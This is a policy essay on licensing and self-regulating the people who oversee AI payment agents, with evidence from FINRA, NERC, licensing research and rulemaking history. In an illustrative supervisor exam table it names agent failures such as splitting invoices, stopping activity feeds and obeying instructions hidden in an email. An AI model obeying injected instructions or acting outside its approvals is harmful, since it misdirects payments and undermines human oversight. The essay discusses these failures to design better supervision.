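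Requiring long courses looks like a poor way to get the benefits of licensing. Many American accountants must complete 150 credit hours of college, about a year more than an ordinary degree. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* found that this rule reduced entry into the profession and raised pay, but accountants subject to it were no more likely to be promoted.

#### An exam that changed behaviour

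The most relevant study, *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020), examined a change to the Series 66, an exam for investment advisers. Rules and ethics made up 80 percent of the exam until 2010, when their share fell to 50 percent to make room for technical material. The study compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who took the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The full sample covered nearly 1.2 million people from 2007 to 2017, according to Word&Way's *Study Finds Ethics Can Be Taught*.

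The difference also appeared in cases of fraud and theft, which people know are wrong without taking an exam. In an MIT Sloan article with the same title, Walsh reports that the effect was strongest among inexperienced advisers. It was often absent among people who had already broken the rules or who worked at firms where misconduct was common, so an exam may have the least effect at the firms that most need it. However, advisers who had taken the older version were more likely to leave employers with scandals, including scandals that were not yet public. A regulator could watch for firms that licensed supervisors keep leaving.

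### Can training stop people trusting software too much?

A supervisor can know every rule and still accept whatever the agent proposes. Experiments suggest that training helps with this, but not reliably.

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the software make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. The experiment was small, and both groups still checked less than they should have.

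Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) gave ordinary people different tutorials before they made predictions with the help of a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about that particular model reduced over-reliance only among people who were good at the task themselves. A supervisor of payment agents may therefore need to understand invoices before a course on AI helps much.

Errors in AI advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The experiment had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

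### What exists for AI

The EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems come closest to a competence rule for supervisors. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the system must let them understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't set an exam, a minimum number of training hours or a public register, so each deployer decides whether its staff are competent.

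In July 2026 Thomas proposed licences for "safety officers" at AI developers. Officers who sign off required safety tests could need a licence from the SRO, which would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another company. The officers would also sit on a joint committee that could warn the SRO's board about new risks. Thomas compares this to the professional bodies of lawyers and actuaries.

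The proposal would help at developers, where executives under pressure may want tests finished quickly. It would not cover the retailer's employee who approves an agent's payments, because a safety officer's job ends well before that point.

### A possible exam for agent supervisors

The exam below is an illustration for people who supervise payment agents. It would take place mostly in a simulator.

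| Part | What the candidate does | What would fail them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Searches an hour of records from 20 agents for payments that lacked a required approval | Missing a payment above the threshold |
| Recognising failures | Watches agents that may split invoices, obey instructions hidden in an email or stop sending data | Mistaking a dead activity feed for a quiet hour, or stopping agents that are working normally |
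| Stopping and reversing | Stops a faulty agent within a minute, then tries to recover the money | Leaving a related agent running, or failing to ask the bank to recall a transfer |
| Reporting | Writes an incident report for the firm and the SRO | Leaving out their own mistakes, or presenting a guess about the cause as fact |

Some of the simulated alarms should be false. Otherwise candidates could pass by stopping everything, and supervisors who do that are expensive to employ. The Series 66 results are also a reason to devote a substantial part of the exam to conduct, including what to do when a manager asks for faster approvals.

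Firms would still need to plant errors in real work, because candidates will concentrate harder in an exam than on a quiet night shift.

The lighter version of this licence would take days of study rather than years. That should keep the number of supervisors from falling much, but it would also make the licence less valuable, so losing it would matter less. A regulator could require more of shift leaders, much as FINRA does of principals.

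### Skills that go out of date

AI companies now release models so often that a supervisor who learned in January how an agent fails may be watching a different model by March. An exam every three years, or even a yearly course, would not keep up.

Much of a supervisor's job changes more slowly than the models do. A supervisor needs to know how to read a log, recall a bank transfer and report an incident whichever model the firm uses. Aviation offers a solution for the parts that change faster. An American pilot needs a general licence and a separate type rating for each large aircraft or jet they command. A supervisor could similarly hold a general licence and take a short test whenever the firm made a major change to its agents.

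For the firm with 210 supervisors, a one-hour test every month would take 2,520 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. Writing the test would be harder, since people may not yet know how a new model fails. Early tests would have to draw on the developer's findings and on incidents at other firms.

### Too many agents for one person

In the earlier example, each agent takes 1,000 unapproved actions a week, or about six an hour. A supervisor with 20 agents has about 30 seconds to review each action. With 200 agents, the supervisor has three seconds, which is too little time to judge an invoice, whatever exam they have passed.

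A licence could make matters worse if it let a firm blame the supervisor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A licensing body should therefore ask how many agents a supervisor was overseeing before it punishes the supervisor for missing something.

Licensing would need to come with a limit on workload, which the licence could help to enforce. American rest rules for airline crews forbid airlines to assign flights that break the rules, and forbid pilots to accept them. Under a similar rule for people who supervise agents, a supervisor told to watch 200 agents would have to refuse if that exceeded the limit.

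## How well have financial and utility self-regulators enforced their rules?

A limit on how many AI agents one person may supervise works only if someone enforces it. Most of the enforcement figures that FINRA and NERC publish measure activity, such as examinations, fines and suspensions. A rise in fines could mean that the regulator has become stricter or that firms are complying less. Compliance, meaning the share of firms that follow the rules, is harder to measure because some violations go undetected. The harm that enforcement prevents is harder still to measure, because nobody can count the frauds and blackouts that didn't happen.

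### FINRA's yearly figures

FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That is roughly one examination every three years for each of its about 3,200 member firms. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

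The table draws on that report and FINRA's *Key Statistics* and *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The fines include disgorgement, the repayment of improper profits.

| Year | Fines ($ million) | Restitution to customers ($ million) | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 246 | 375 | 2 |
| 2021 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 269 | 386 | 1 |
| 2022 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 227 | 328 | 7 |
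| 2023 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 178 | 257 | 5 |
| 2024 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 182 | 354 | 4 |
| 2025 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 187 | 235 | 1 |

FINRA barred 24 percent fewer people in 2025 than in 2020 and suspended 37 percent fewer. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. Total fines would have fallen by 15 percent without a single $26 million fine against Robinhood for poor supervision and weak controls on money laundering, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

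These figures don't show whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct. FINRA may also be settling more problems informally, which the figures leave out. In 2025 it expanded a programme that lets firms fix some problems without a formal review, and it offered staff voluntary buyouts as part of a reorganisation.

FINRA has little financial reason to fine anyone, because its operating budget assumes it will collect no fines. In 2025, after trading volume and industry revenues rose, it rebated $150 million to member firms, about twice what the industry paid in fines.

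### Advisers who keep working after misconduct

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the best evidence on individual misconduct. It used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million people who worked in the industry between 2005 and 2015. Its definition of misconduct included customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, penalties from regulators, some criminal cases, and dismissals after allegations.

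About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records. More than a third of offenders were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

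A settlement doesn't prove guilt, since a firm may pay a weak claim to save legal costs. Some misconduct also goes unreported because customers never notice it. The study still shows a weakness in relying on employers and a public register to remove bad advisers, because less careful firms hire the ones that careful firms fire. A register of licensed agent supervisors could have the same problem if firms that want fast approvals hire people whom other firms dismissed for not reading the requests.

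The register has also been incomplete. A broker can ask arbitrators to recommend expungement, which removes a customer's complaint from BrokerCheck once a court confirms the recommendation. Customers who have already settled have little reason to object. The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members represent customers, found that arbitrators granted about 97 percent of such requests in settled cases between mid-2009 and the end of 2011. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob later found that brokers who had obtained an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the deleted complaints had contained useful warnings.

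FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. Requests that brokers file separately from a customer's case now go to three specially trained arbitrators, who must all agree, and state regulators can take part.

### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford both ran Ponzi schemes, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. Both frauds went on for years at firms that FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, examined. FINRA's board appointed a special committee to find out what its examiners had missed, and the committee reported in 2009.

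Stanford's brokerage in Houston sold certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. Investors held about $7 billion of them when the SEC sued in February 2009. The committee found that the NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Its staff investigated but were unsure whether certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities, and so whether they had authority over them. In 2007 FINRA fined the brokerage $10,000 for misleading sales material about the certificates.

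The SEC did no better. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that its Fort Worth office examined Stanford's business four times between 1997 and 2004 and suspected fraud each time. The office's enforcement staff made no serious attempt to stop the suspected fraud until late 2005.

FINRA regularly examined Madoff's brokerage, which did real trading for other firms. The fraud took place in a separate business that managed clients' money, and FINRA had no authority over it because Congress had made the SEC responsible for investment advisers. The committee nevertheless concluded that FINRA's examiners had come across several facts they should have pursued.

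The SEC had the authority that FINRA lacked. Its inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never checked with an independent party that Madoff had made the trades he reported. In one examination, they drafted a letter asking the NASD for trading data but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when the financial crisis led clients to try to withdraw more money than he had. They had lost close to $20 billion of the money they had invested.

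These cases reflect badly on FINRA, but they don't show that a government agency would have done better. Both regulators had warnings and relied too much on what the firms told them. An examiner of AI agents could easily repeat the mistake by accepting a firm's logs without comparing them with its bank's records. The uncertainty over authority could also recur if a body that supervised only developers received a complaint about how a retailer ran its agents.

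### NERC's violations and penalties

NERC and its regional entities received 863 reports of possible violations in the first half of 2025, according to NERC's *2025 CMEP and ORCP Mid Year Report* (2025). The companies' own controls found nearly 80 percent of them. Less than 10 percent of the violations that NERC and the regional entities processed in that period posed a moderate or serious risk to the grid. Most reported violations concern computer security. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five security standards drew more than 800 violations in 2025, compared with 89 for the most-reported standard on planning and operating the grid.

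NERC treats a large number of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at finding their own mistakes. That may be right, but companies could also be making more mistakes. The *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the regional entity for the western region, found that self-reports about security there had risen by 50 percent in four years. WECC says that strong internal controls, new versions of standards and failures in companies' compliance programmes can all affect the number.

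The regional entities also rely on companies to check themselves. In early 2024, self-certifications made up 77 percent of their monitoring and spot checks another 8 percent, according to NERC's *Five-Year Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessment Report* (2024). Only 15 percent involved full on-site audits. This system depends on companies answering honestly. In October 2025 the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 for giving false information in an audit, which Mondaq describes as a rare penalty. Its rarity could mean that companies seldom lie to auditors or that auditors seldom catch them.

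#### The $10 million security case

In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations but did not name the company. E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* identified it as Duke Energy, which served more than 7 million electricity customers. Duke had reported most of the violations itself, according to CIO Dive, and it was unclear whether hackers had ever got in. The penalty notice, quoted in Steptoe's *As cyberattacks loom so does regulators increased scrutiny of utilities cybersecurity systems*, said management had "passively accepted" earlier violations and let systemic problems continue for more than five years.

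Duke's penalty was a record for a case that NERC brought on its own. Florida Power & Light had agreed to pay $25 million in 2009, after FERC and NERC jointly investigated a 2008 blackout in Florida. Duke's penalty was still small for a company of its size, equal to about a day and a half of its 2018 profit.

Most penalties are much smaller. *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties* (Mann, 2026) reports separate settlements with two utilities totaling $180,000. A recent $1.25 million settlement with Entergy was unusually large. According to RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)*, Entergy's regional entity said staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power.

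### Is the grid more reliable because of enforcement?

Some measures of grid reliability have improved. NERC (2025) reported that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the grid recovered in half the average time for earlier storms of that strength. Power plants have also performed better in cold weather.

Other measures have worsened. American Public Power Association (2026) reports that the unplanned outage rate for conventional power plants was 9.2 percent in 2025, up from the usual 7 to 8 percent. Coal and gas plants accounted for most of the increase. In its 2024 assessment, NERC credited its own work, along with that of industry and governments, for "high and improving grid performance", but acknowledged in a footnote that plant outages were increasing.

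Enforcement is only one possible cause of either trend. Utilities have built new lines and batteries, some winters have been mild, and old coal plants break down more often. After a winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, the state passed its own law requiring plants to prepare for cold, while NERC was working on mandatory cold-weather standards. Texas plants have performed better since, but it is hard to say which rule caused the improvement.

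There is also no good comparison group, because the standards bind large utilities almost everywhere in the country. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt, but their grids are small and isolated.

The absence of another huge blackout proves little either. The two largest in the American Northeast came in 1965 and 2003, 38 years apart. Suppose that the chance of one is 1 in 38 each year, whether or not anyone enforces standards:

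chance of 19 years without such a blackout = (37/38)^19 ≈ 60 percent

The record since 2007 therefore doesn't show whether enforcement worked well or achieved nothing, since one would expect about the same record in either case.

The new performance measures NERC proposed in its *ERO Assessment Compliance Filing 2025* (2025) mainly track its procedures, such as how many violations its regional entities process each year. FERC can use these figures to spot a backlog, but not to tell whether the grid is safer.

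### Are government regulators better?

Government regulators of capital markets impose larger penalties on average than FINRA, possibly because they deal with larger offenders. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Enforcement data for calendar 2024* found that the government regulators' average sanction was $28 million in 2024, though a few enormous cases raised the average and the median was $400,000. FINRA's average was about $158,000, based on Eversheds Sutherland's totals. FINRA brings many cases against individual brokers, and about nine in ten of its member firms are small.

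FINRA has inspected its firms more often than the SEC has inspected investment advisers. SEC staff reported in 2011 that the agency had examined 9 percent of advisers in the previous fiscal year. At that rate, an adviser would be examined once every 11 years, compared with about once every three years for a FINRA firm in 2025. FINRA is funded by industry fees, while the SEC depends on Congress for its budget, which probably explains part of the gap.

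A government agency can also be lenient with companies that report their own violations. FERC closed without a penalty all 153 self-reported matters it disclosed for 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *What 2025 enforcement actions show about FERC's priorities*. NERC's leniency toward minor self-reports is therefore not clear evidence of industry capture.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of self-regulation. A better test would compare similar firms after some of them moved to a different regulator. Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar (2019) studied such a case, although both regulators were public. After the financial crisis, Congress transferred medium-sized investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators. Complaints against those advisers rose by 30 to 40 percent of their usual rate, relative to advisers who stayed with the SEC, and rose more in states whose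 regulators had fewer resources. The result suggests that a regulator's budget and staff matter a great deal to how well it supervises firms, whether government or industry runs it.

In a 2005 economic model by Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, an SRO that serves its members investigates fraud less than customers would like. If a government agency can step in with its own investigations, the SRO becomes stricter to keep the agency away. The history of nuclear power fits this prediction, but it would be hard to test on FINRA or NERC because a government agency has supervised each for as long as it has been a mandatory regulator.

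### Do the penalties outweigh the savings?

A fine deters a firm only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the firm gains by cheating. FINRA's fines look too small to do that, at least for large firms. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that only ten fines in 2025 reached $1 million. Its figures imply that those ten made up at least $42 million of the roughly $75 million total. The other 421 cases, some of which involved no fine, would then have averaged less than $80,000.

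The firm in the earlier example, which cut its supervisors from 210 to 21, would save about $13 million a year if each supervisor cost $69,000 a year. FINRA's largest fine of 2025 would equal two years of those savings, and an $80,000 fine would equal a little over two days.

The chance of detection makes the gap wider. Nobody knows that chance for FINRA or NERC, because it depends on how many violations go undiscovered. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated it for a different offence, corporate fraud at listed companies. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. If missing supervisors were detected at the same rate, a fine would have to exceed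 $39 million to cancel out one year's savings. At a 5 percent chance of detection, it would have to exceed $261 million.

Companies caught breaking rules can also lose money through damage to their reputations. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that this damage cost companies that had misled their investors more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found almost no such effect for companies that broke environmental laws, probably because the pollution harmed outsiders and not the companies' own customers or investors. A bank whose agents lose customers' money might therefore lose a lot of business, while a firm whose agents mostly harm strangers would have less to fear beyond the fine.

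#### Exclusion

Being barred from an industry can cost a person far more than a fine because, like losing a supervisor's licence, it takes away years of higher pay. A bar also works against people who can't pay a fine, and it keeps offenders away from new customers.

FINRA rarely bars people. In 2025 it barred 187, about one in 3,400 of those it oversees. Barred brokers may also find similar work in related fields. Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson (2022) found that thousands of people who had left FINRA's register still worked under other financial regulators, such as the state agencies that license insurance sellers. A bar on supervisors of AI agents would be even weaker if it covered only one industry, because much of their work would be the same in a bank, a shop or a hospital.

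Expelling a firm is the heaviest penalty, but FINRA used it only 20 times between 2020 and 2025. It is also hard to use on a big firm. FINRA fined UBS Financial Services $20 million for failures in its money laundering controls, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*. As with Heartland, expelling a firm of that size would hurt many innocent customers, so the threat is not very credible. Suspending one line of business would be a more credible threat. For example, a regulator could forbid a firm to run payment agents for three months while its other work continued.

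### What this record predicts for agents

FINRA received nearly 12,000 complaints directly from investors in 2024, and much of the misconduct data that Egan and his colleagues used came from customer disputes. Breaches of a minimum standard for supervising AI agents would produce far fewer complaints. For example, an unsupervised agent that pays suppliers will pay the right one most of the time, and a supplier it overpays has little reason to report the error.

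Self-reports would help reveal accidents. If an activity feed failed for a weekend, many firms would probably report it, as utilities report faulty equipment, especially if reporting it spared them a fine. Duke's case suggests that self-reports can even reveal long-standing neglect by managers. But Duke knew that auditors would visit and might find the violations anyway. A firm that had secretly told its supervisors to approve everything would have much less reason to confess, since its logs could look normal to an auditor.

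If an SRO for AI agents copied FINRA and NERC, it would therefore probably record many late reports and missing log entries, impose mostly small fines, and learn of serious cuts in human supervision only after an expensive accident, and its yearly figures could look reassuring even while those cuts were being made.

The SRO could do better by planting test payments at randomly chosen firms. This would catch inattentive supervisors without waiting for a victim, and would let the SRO estimate how many firms were breaking the rule. Suppose the tests suggested that 500 of 5,000 firms fell short, and the SRO had penalised 50 of them that year. The chance of detection would then be about 10 percent, so to deter a firm that saved $13 million a year by breaking the rule, the SRO would need to impose a penalty of more than $130 million, or a suspension that cost the firm as much.

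## Can a self-regulator write rules as fast as agents change?

Even a $130 million penalty would do little good if the rule it enforced no longer suited the agents firms were running. Important FINRA and NERC rules have taken two to nine years, and government agencies have sometimes been quicker, even though supporters of SROs often say that industry experts can update rules faster than a government agency can.

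### How long rules have taken

Each clock in the table starts at the first public consultation or proposal, or at the event that exposed the problem.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's supervision rule (3110) | Consultation, May 2008 | In force, December 2014 | 6.5 years |
| FINRA's exam for algorithm designers | Consultation, early 2015 | In force, January 2017 | About 2 years |
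| NERC's standard on solar, wind and batteries | Blue Cut fire, August 2016 | FERC approval, July 2025 | 9 years |
| NERC's cold-weather standard | Texas outages, February 2021 | In force, October 2024 | 3.6 years |
| SEC's market access rule | Proposal, January 2010 | Main compliance date, July 2011 | 1.5 years |
| Futures regulator's rule on electronic trading | Consultation, 2013 | Compliance date, July 2021 | About 8 years |
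| Texas's cold-weather rule | Texas outages, February 2021 | Compliance date, December 2021 | Under 10 months |

The SEC's review, which can last at most 240 days, caused little of FINRA's delay. The SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) trace the initial 45-day deadline to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to Courthouse News, the changes were partly meant to help SROs respond quickly to problems.

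FINRA's exam rule for algorithm designers drew one comment letter, and the SEC approved it 43 days after publication. But FINRA had consulted for about a year before filing the rule, and firms then had until 30 January 2017 to comply, National Law Review reports.

Rule 3110 was more controversial. WilmerHale's *SEC Approves New Consolidated FINRA Supervision Rules* (2014) recounts that the 2008 draft drew many comment letters. The version that FINRA filed in 2011 and soon withdrew would have made firms supervise business unrelated to securities. FINRA dropped that requirement, and the SEC approved the next version in about six months. Firms then had almost another year to prepare. The delay did little harm because the old supervision rules applied throughout, but a first rule on AI agents would have no predecessor to apply in the meantime.

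The SEC can also take all the time it is allowed. In 2011 the exchanges and FINRA proposed new rules for halting the whole stock market in a crash. After receiving seven comment letters, the SEC (2011) extended its first deadline to 90 days. It approved the rules on 31 May 2012, the 240th and last day allowed, and they took effect in April 2013.

### Solar farms and frozen power plants

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused faults on nearby power lines. Solar farms producing about 1,200 megawatts cut their output or shut off, although nothing was wrong with them. Some of their inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had wrongly detected a dangerous drop in frequency during the brief disturbance.

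NERC responded with alerts, voluntary guidelines and a limited change to an existing standard. Solar farms kept dropping out, including in two large incidents near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards, with the first batch due in November 2024. NERC met that deadline, even though voters had rejected a draft that summer. FERC then took almost nine months to approve the standard that requires solar farms, wind farms and batteries to stay connected during a disturbance.

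The order and everything after it took 21 months. More time was lost in the seven years before the order, because nobody with authority had yet decided that guidance was failing. An SRO for AI agents could lose time in the same way.

NERC moved faster after the Texas outages of February 2021, but its cold-weather standard went through three versions. FERC approved the first in February 2023 and told NERC to fix its vague exceptions for plants that could not comply. In June 2024, before that version took effect, FERC approved a second to replace it and again asked for changes. It approved the third in September 2025.

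NERC can move much faster under pressure. In 2026, it sent FERC its data center standards four months after the order, but FERC still has to approve them.

### Are government agencies slower?

Automated trading is a useful test because SROs and two government agencies had to deal with it. The SROs acted first after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The exchanges and FINRA proposed to pause trading in any large company's stock that moved 10 percent in five minutes, and the SEC approved the plan on 10 June, five weeks after the crash.

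The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, took far longer. It began with a 2013 consultation of more than 120 questions, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, would have required some trading firms to register, adopt specific risk controls and keep their source code available to the government. Commenters called it overly prescriptive, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), and the agency replaced it with three short principles for exchanges.

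That comparison favours SROs, but the SEC's market access rule supports the opposite conclusion. The SEC proposed it in January 2010 and adopted it that November. It took less time than FINRA's rule, even though it made brokers build controls that block bad orders, which is much harder than having some programmers take an exam.

The Texas outages allow a closer comparison, because a state agency and NERC faced the same problem. Texas passed a law within four months. The state's utility commission adopted its first rule in October 2021 and gave power plants until 1 December to prepare for winter. NERC's standard became enforceable almost three years later. Texas had only one state's power plants to consider, and its first rule was a stopgap that it replaced in 2022, but that rule legally bound the plants for the next winter.

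These few cases don't show that SROs are consistently faster. A recent disaster, a narrow rule and weak opposition seem to matter more than who writes the rule. An SRO's technical staff may draft faster, but a government agency must then approve the SRO's rules, a step the agency's own rules don't need.

### How much agents change in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress has since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated on 20 November, and reports that the update showed continued exponential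 growth for some abilities.

A rule that takes 24 months, about as long as FINRA's exam for algorithm designers, would arrive after this much change:

growth = 2^(length of cycle ÷ doubling time)

- doubling every four months: 2^(24/4) = 64-fold
- doubling every seven months: 2^(24/7) ≈ 11-fold

If agents could do a one-hour task when drafting began, then by the time the rule took effect they would be able to do a 64-hour task (about eight working days) at the faster pace, or an 11-hour task at the slower pace. Rule 3110 took six and a half years. Over that period, even at the slower pace, the length of task agents could do would grow more than 2,000-fold.

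The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. If the doubling time is four months, a 10 percent error in either direction would put two-year growth between 44-fold and 102-fold.

It is less clear what such growth means for a supervisor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure describes task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run alone. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can check the answers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

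Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests greatly overstate what models can do in real work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. Invoices are often messy, so payment agents may also improve more slowly than the tests suggest. But even if the length of the tasks they can complete doubled only once a year, it would quadruple during a two-year rulemaking.

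### Which parts of a rule go out of date

In the illustrative payment rule, the limit of 20 agents per supervisor would probably become outdated first. If agents took four times as many actions, the supervisor would have less than eight seconds for each action instead of 30, and the limit would have to fall to five agents to restore the full 30 seconds. But if agents also made fewer mistakes, or software separated the risky actions from the routine ones, one person might safely watch 50. So a regulator cannot rely on tightening the limit every year.

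The two percent review would become expensive as agents took more actions. With four times as many, the firm in the earlier example would need 100 reviewers instead of 25. A rule requiring a fixed sample would stay practical for longer, because 20,000 randomly chosen actions measure the error rate almost as precisely among four million as among one million. The one-minute limit for stopping an agent would also offer less protection, because a faster agent could send more payments within that minute.

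Other parts of the rule would need little updating. The firm can name a responsible person, give that person the power to stop the agent, and keep logs, whatever the model can do. Similar duties in FINRA's rules have lasted. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) makes a principal who uses an automated tool to supervise responsible for the result, including any deficiency in the tool's criteria. FINRA also holds a firm responsible for its trading algorithm even if another company built it, according to the SEC order on the exam for designers. Both statements came years before AI agents but would make sense if applied to them.

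In Rule 3110, FINRA also dropped a numerical threshold. An older rule required closer supervision of managers who still sold to customers if their revenue passed a set amount. FINRA replaced that requirement with its general limits on conflicts of interest, which cover all supervisors.

### Faster ways to change a rule

One way to keep up is to require a result and let firms choose how to achieve it. The CFTC did this when it dropped Regulation AT. Its new principles require exchanges to have rules and risk controls that prevent, detect and limit disruptions. The CFTC adopted them less than six months after proposing them, and exchanges had until July 2021 to comply. According to S&P Global, the agency's chairman, Heath Tarbert, said Regulation AT would have frozen a set of controls in time.

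The principles left firms less certain of what they had to do. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, concerned that the principles might change little and that undefined terms could confuse firms (Mayer Brown, 2020). The CFTC reduced the uncertainty by describing "acceptable practices" that satisfy the principles. An SRO could similarly require "effective supervision" of payment agents and accept 20 agents per supervisor as one way to provide it. With only the outcome-based duty, a firm that wanted to cut supervisors could easily argue that its supervision was still effective.

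An SRO could also put the numbers in a technical annex that its staff can change. The Consolidated Audit Trail works partly this way. Its operator publishes the detailed formats brokers must use and can make minor changes itself, but major changes need a vote of the exchanges and FINRA. This saves time but gives brokers less say over changes they have to pay to program.

Some SRO rule changes, including many on fees, take effect as soon as the SRO files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC (2021) used this power to suspend exchanges' new charges for connections to other companies' data. The same arrangement could work for a limit on the number of agents per supervisor, but a firm may need 21 supervisors under one limit and 210 under another, so the limit is too important for the SRO's staff to set freely. The main rule could fix a range, such as 5 to 50, and let staff move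 the limit within it.

Emergency rules are faster still. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in about 800 financial stocks almost overnight. The ban ended less than three weeks later, and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, later said its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits. For agents, an emergency rule would make most sense if a widely used model had a dangerous flaw, since the SRO could order firms to pause agents that used it. It would work poorly for setting staffing levels, because firms could not hire and train people in time.

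A self-regulator can issue guidance quickly because guidance creates no new duty, and it can later turn that guidance into a rule. FINRA issued guidance on reviewing electronic messages in 2007 and made parts of it binding when Rule 3110 took effect in 2014. In the meantime, firms could learn what worked. But guidance may fail where compliance is expensive. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, NERC published a voluntary guideline on preparing power plants for winter. In 2021, plants froze again and far more people lost power. A firm that could save $13 million a year by ignoring guidance on supervisors would have a strong reason to ignore it.

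An expiry date lets a regulator adopt a rule before it is sure of the details. The trading pauses that the SEC approved after the flash crash began as a six-month pilot. Within a week, mistaken trades in Washington Post shares triggered a pause. The exchanges and FINRA extended the pilot while they developed a better system, which blocks trades too far from a stock's recent price. That system started in 2013 and remained a pilot until 2019, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee a prompt decision.

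Firms may also put off hiring supervisors if they expect a rule to lapse soon. To discourage this, the SRO could set the limit on agents per supervisor to fall from 20 to 10 after a year unless it renews or changes the limit. Firms that want to keep the higher limit would then have a reason to run tests with planted errors and share the results before the deadline.

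## What legal authority would the body need, and what limits do courts set?

A body that lowered the limit from 20 agents per supervisor to 10 would force many firms to hire more supervisors. A private body would need a statute to give it that power, and US courts restrict how much power a statute can give to private parties.

### Why a private body cannot have the last word

The main restriction is the private nondelegation doctrine, which goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 law meant to stabilise the coal industry. Under the law, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed maximum working hours with representatives of most of their miners, other producers had to follow the agreement or pay a heavy tax. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers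 who made the rule could have interests opposed to those of the rivals bound by it.

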